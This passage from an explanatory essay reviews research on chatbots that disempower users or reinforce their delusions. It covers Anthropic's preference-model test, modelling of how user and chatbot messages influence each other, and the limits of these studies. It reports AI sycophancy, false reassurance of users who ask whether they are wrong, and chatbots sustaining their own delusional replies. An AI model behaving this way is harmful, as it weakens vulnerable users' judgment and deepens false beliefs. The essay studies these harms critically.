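The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that a company training directly on such ratings could reward disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested whether an ordinary preference model at Anthropic already rewarded it. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with the preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Anthropic's training signal was therefore better than raw user approval, but it did little to reduce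 disempowerment.

### Whether the problem is growing

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued for several months, which a single change of model doesn't explain well. People also brought more personal subjects to Claude over this period, but the rate rose within those subjects too.

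The people giving ratings may have changed instead. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer reasons to give failed code a thumbs down, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so if the increase is real, more flattery is unlikely to fully explain it.

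### Severe cases and a rare problem

The two studies answer different questions, though one can seem alarming and the other reassuring. Moore and colleagues show what happens in severe cases but can't say how many there are. Sharma and colleagues estimate how rare severe conversations are, but they see each one in isolation and seldom learn what happened to the person afterward.

That second limitation matters a good deal for slow escalation. One of the 19 people had 984 separate conversations, and half of the conversations in the collected logs had 14 messages or fewer. Many of these would look harmless in a random sample, and Tess's exchange about Omar probably would too. A study of single conversations can detect a belief that grows over one long night, but tends to miss one that grows through short conversations over two months.

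A rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are affected. The roughly 1,100 severe cases of reality distortion in Anthropic's sample could have come from that many users or from far fewer who returned every day. Chatbots from different companies may also behave differently and attract different people. Most of the messages in the logs that could be traced to a specific model came from GPT-4o, while about 60% of Anthropic's sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from a different developer.

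The figures of one in 1,300 and below could be too low, because the first filter missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, and people who acted on bad advice often had no reason to return and mention it. They could also be too high, because when something is this rare, false alarms in even a very small share of ordinary conversations can make up much of the total. More than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so that figure would include a severe rating for a moderate case. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model. To its credit, it published results that reflect badly on Claude, and it released the rating instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis.

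Another count comes from psychiatric records. Moore and colleagues cite a review of case notes from a large psychiatric service, in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The count is very partial because it leaves out everyone who never saw a psychiatrist or never mentioned the chatbot.

### Do users drive these exchanges?

In its summary, Anthropic says that users "are not being passively manipulated." They ask Claude what to do, whether they are wrong and what to write, and they usually accept the answer. The blogger John Gruber (2025) made a related objection to the Times report on Torres. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw no evidence that it had caused them. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and those technologies often supplied the content of an illness that would have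 developed anyway.

The objection is right about many of the cases in Anthropic's data. Someone who asks for a breakup message and sends it has delegated a task, perhaps unwisely, but Claude has not manipulated them unless it also discouraged them from thinking it over. However, a user who asks a question does not control the answer. Users in the conversations about persecution asked Claude, "Am I crazy?" Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and each time it had an opportunity to stop him. Falsely reassuring someone who asks such a question weakens their judgment, even though they requested an opinion.

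*The Dynamics of Delusion* tests whether the chatbot's replies changed what users believed, using the logs of 19 people from the same project. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages. In the model, each delusional message makes another more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. The model separately estimates the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages.

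Users often introduced the delusion, and the chatbot then kept it going. A delusional message from a user had the strongest immediate effect, making a delusional reply much more likely, but half of this influence faded in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall and took two and a half turns to fade by half. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. This is plausible because a chatbot's own earlier messages are part of its context.

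This two-way model fits better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot, which counts against the view that chatbots merely echo what people would have thought anyway. However, with about 390,000 messages, even a small influence would be statistically significant. The result also shows only that one message tends to follow another, which doesn't establish that the first caused the second. If a user is already absorbed in a theory about time travel, the chatbot's message about it will predict the user's next message about it, even if the user would have written the same thing in a diary. The model also uses labels that human raters often disagreed about. Everyone in the sample had become delusional, so it leaves out people who dismissed a strange idea after their chatbot encouraged it.

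Weilnhammer and colleagues ran an experiment in which they replaced bad replies, and the results also suggest that chatbots sustain their own mistakes, but the user was simulated by a program. No experiment has shown that a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional, and no ethics board would allow an attempt.

Neither the logs nor Anthropic's sample can fill this gap, because neither includes matched people who brought the same ideas to a less agreeable chatbot. They also can't be used to test premise 1, because neither study compares users who knew what shaped the replies with users who did not. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore attributes the spirals to miscalibration, not a malicious purpose. He says the systems tend to prolong conversations and defer to the user, and have no good way to slow a conversation that starts to spiral.

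Companies could get closer to an answer without deliberately harming anyone. They often release a new model to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random and followed both groups for several weeks, they could see whether a less sycophantic model led to fewer escalating conversations among people who started with similar ideas. But following users across conversations raises privacy problems that Anthropic avoided by looking at each conversation separately.
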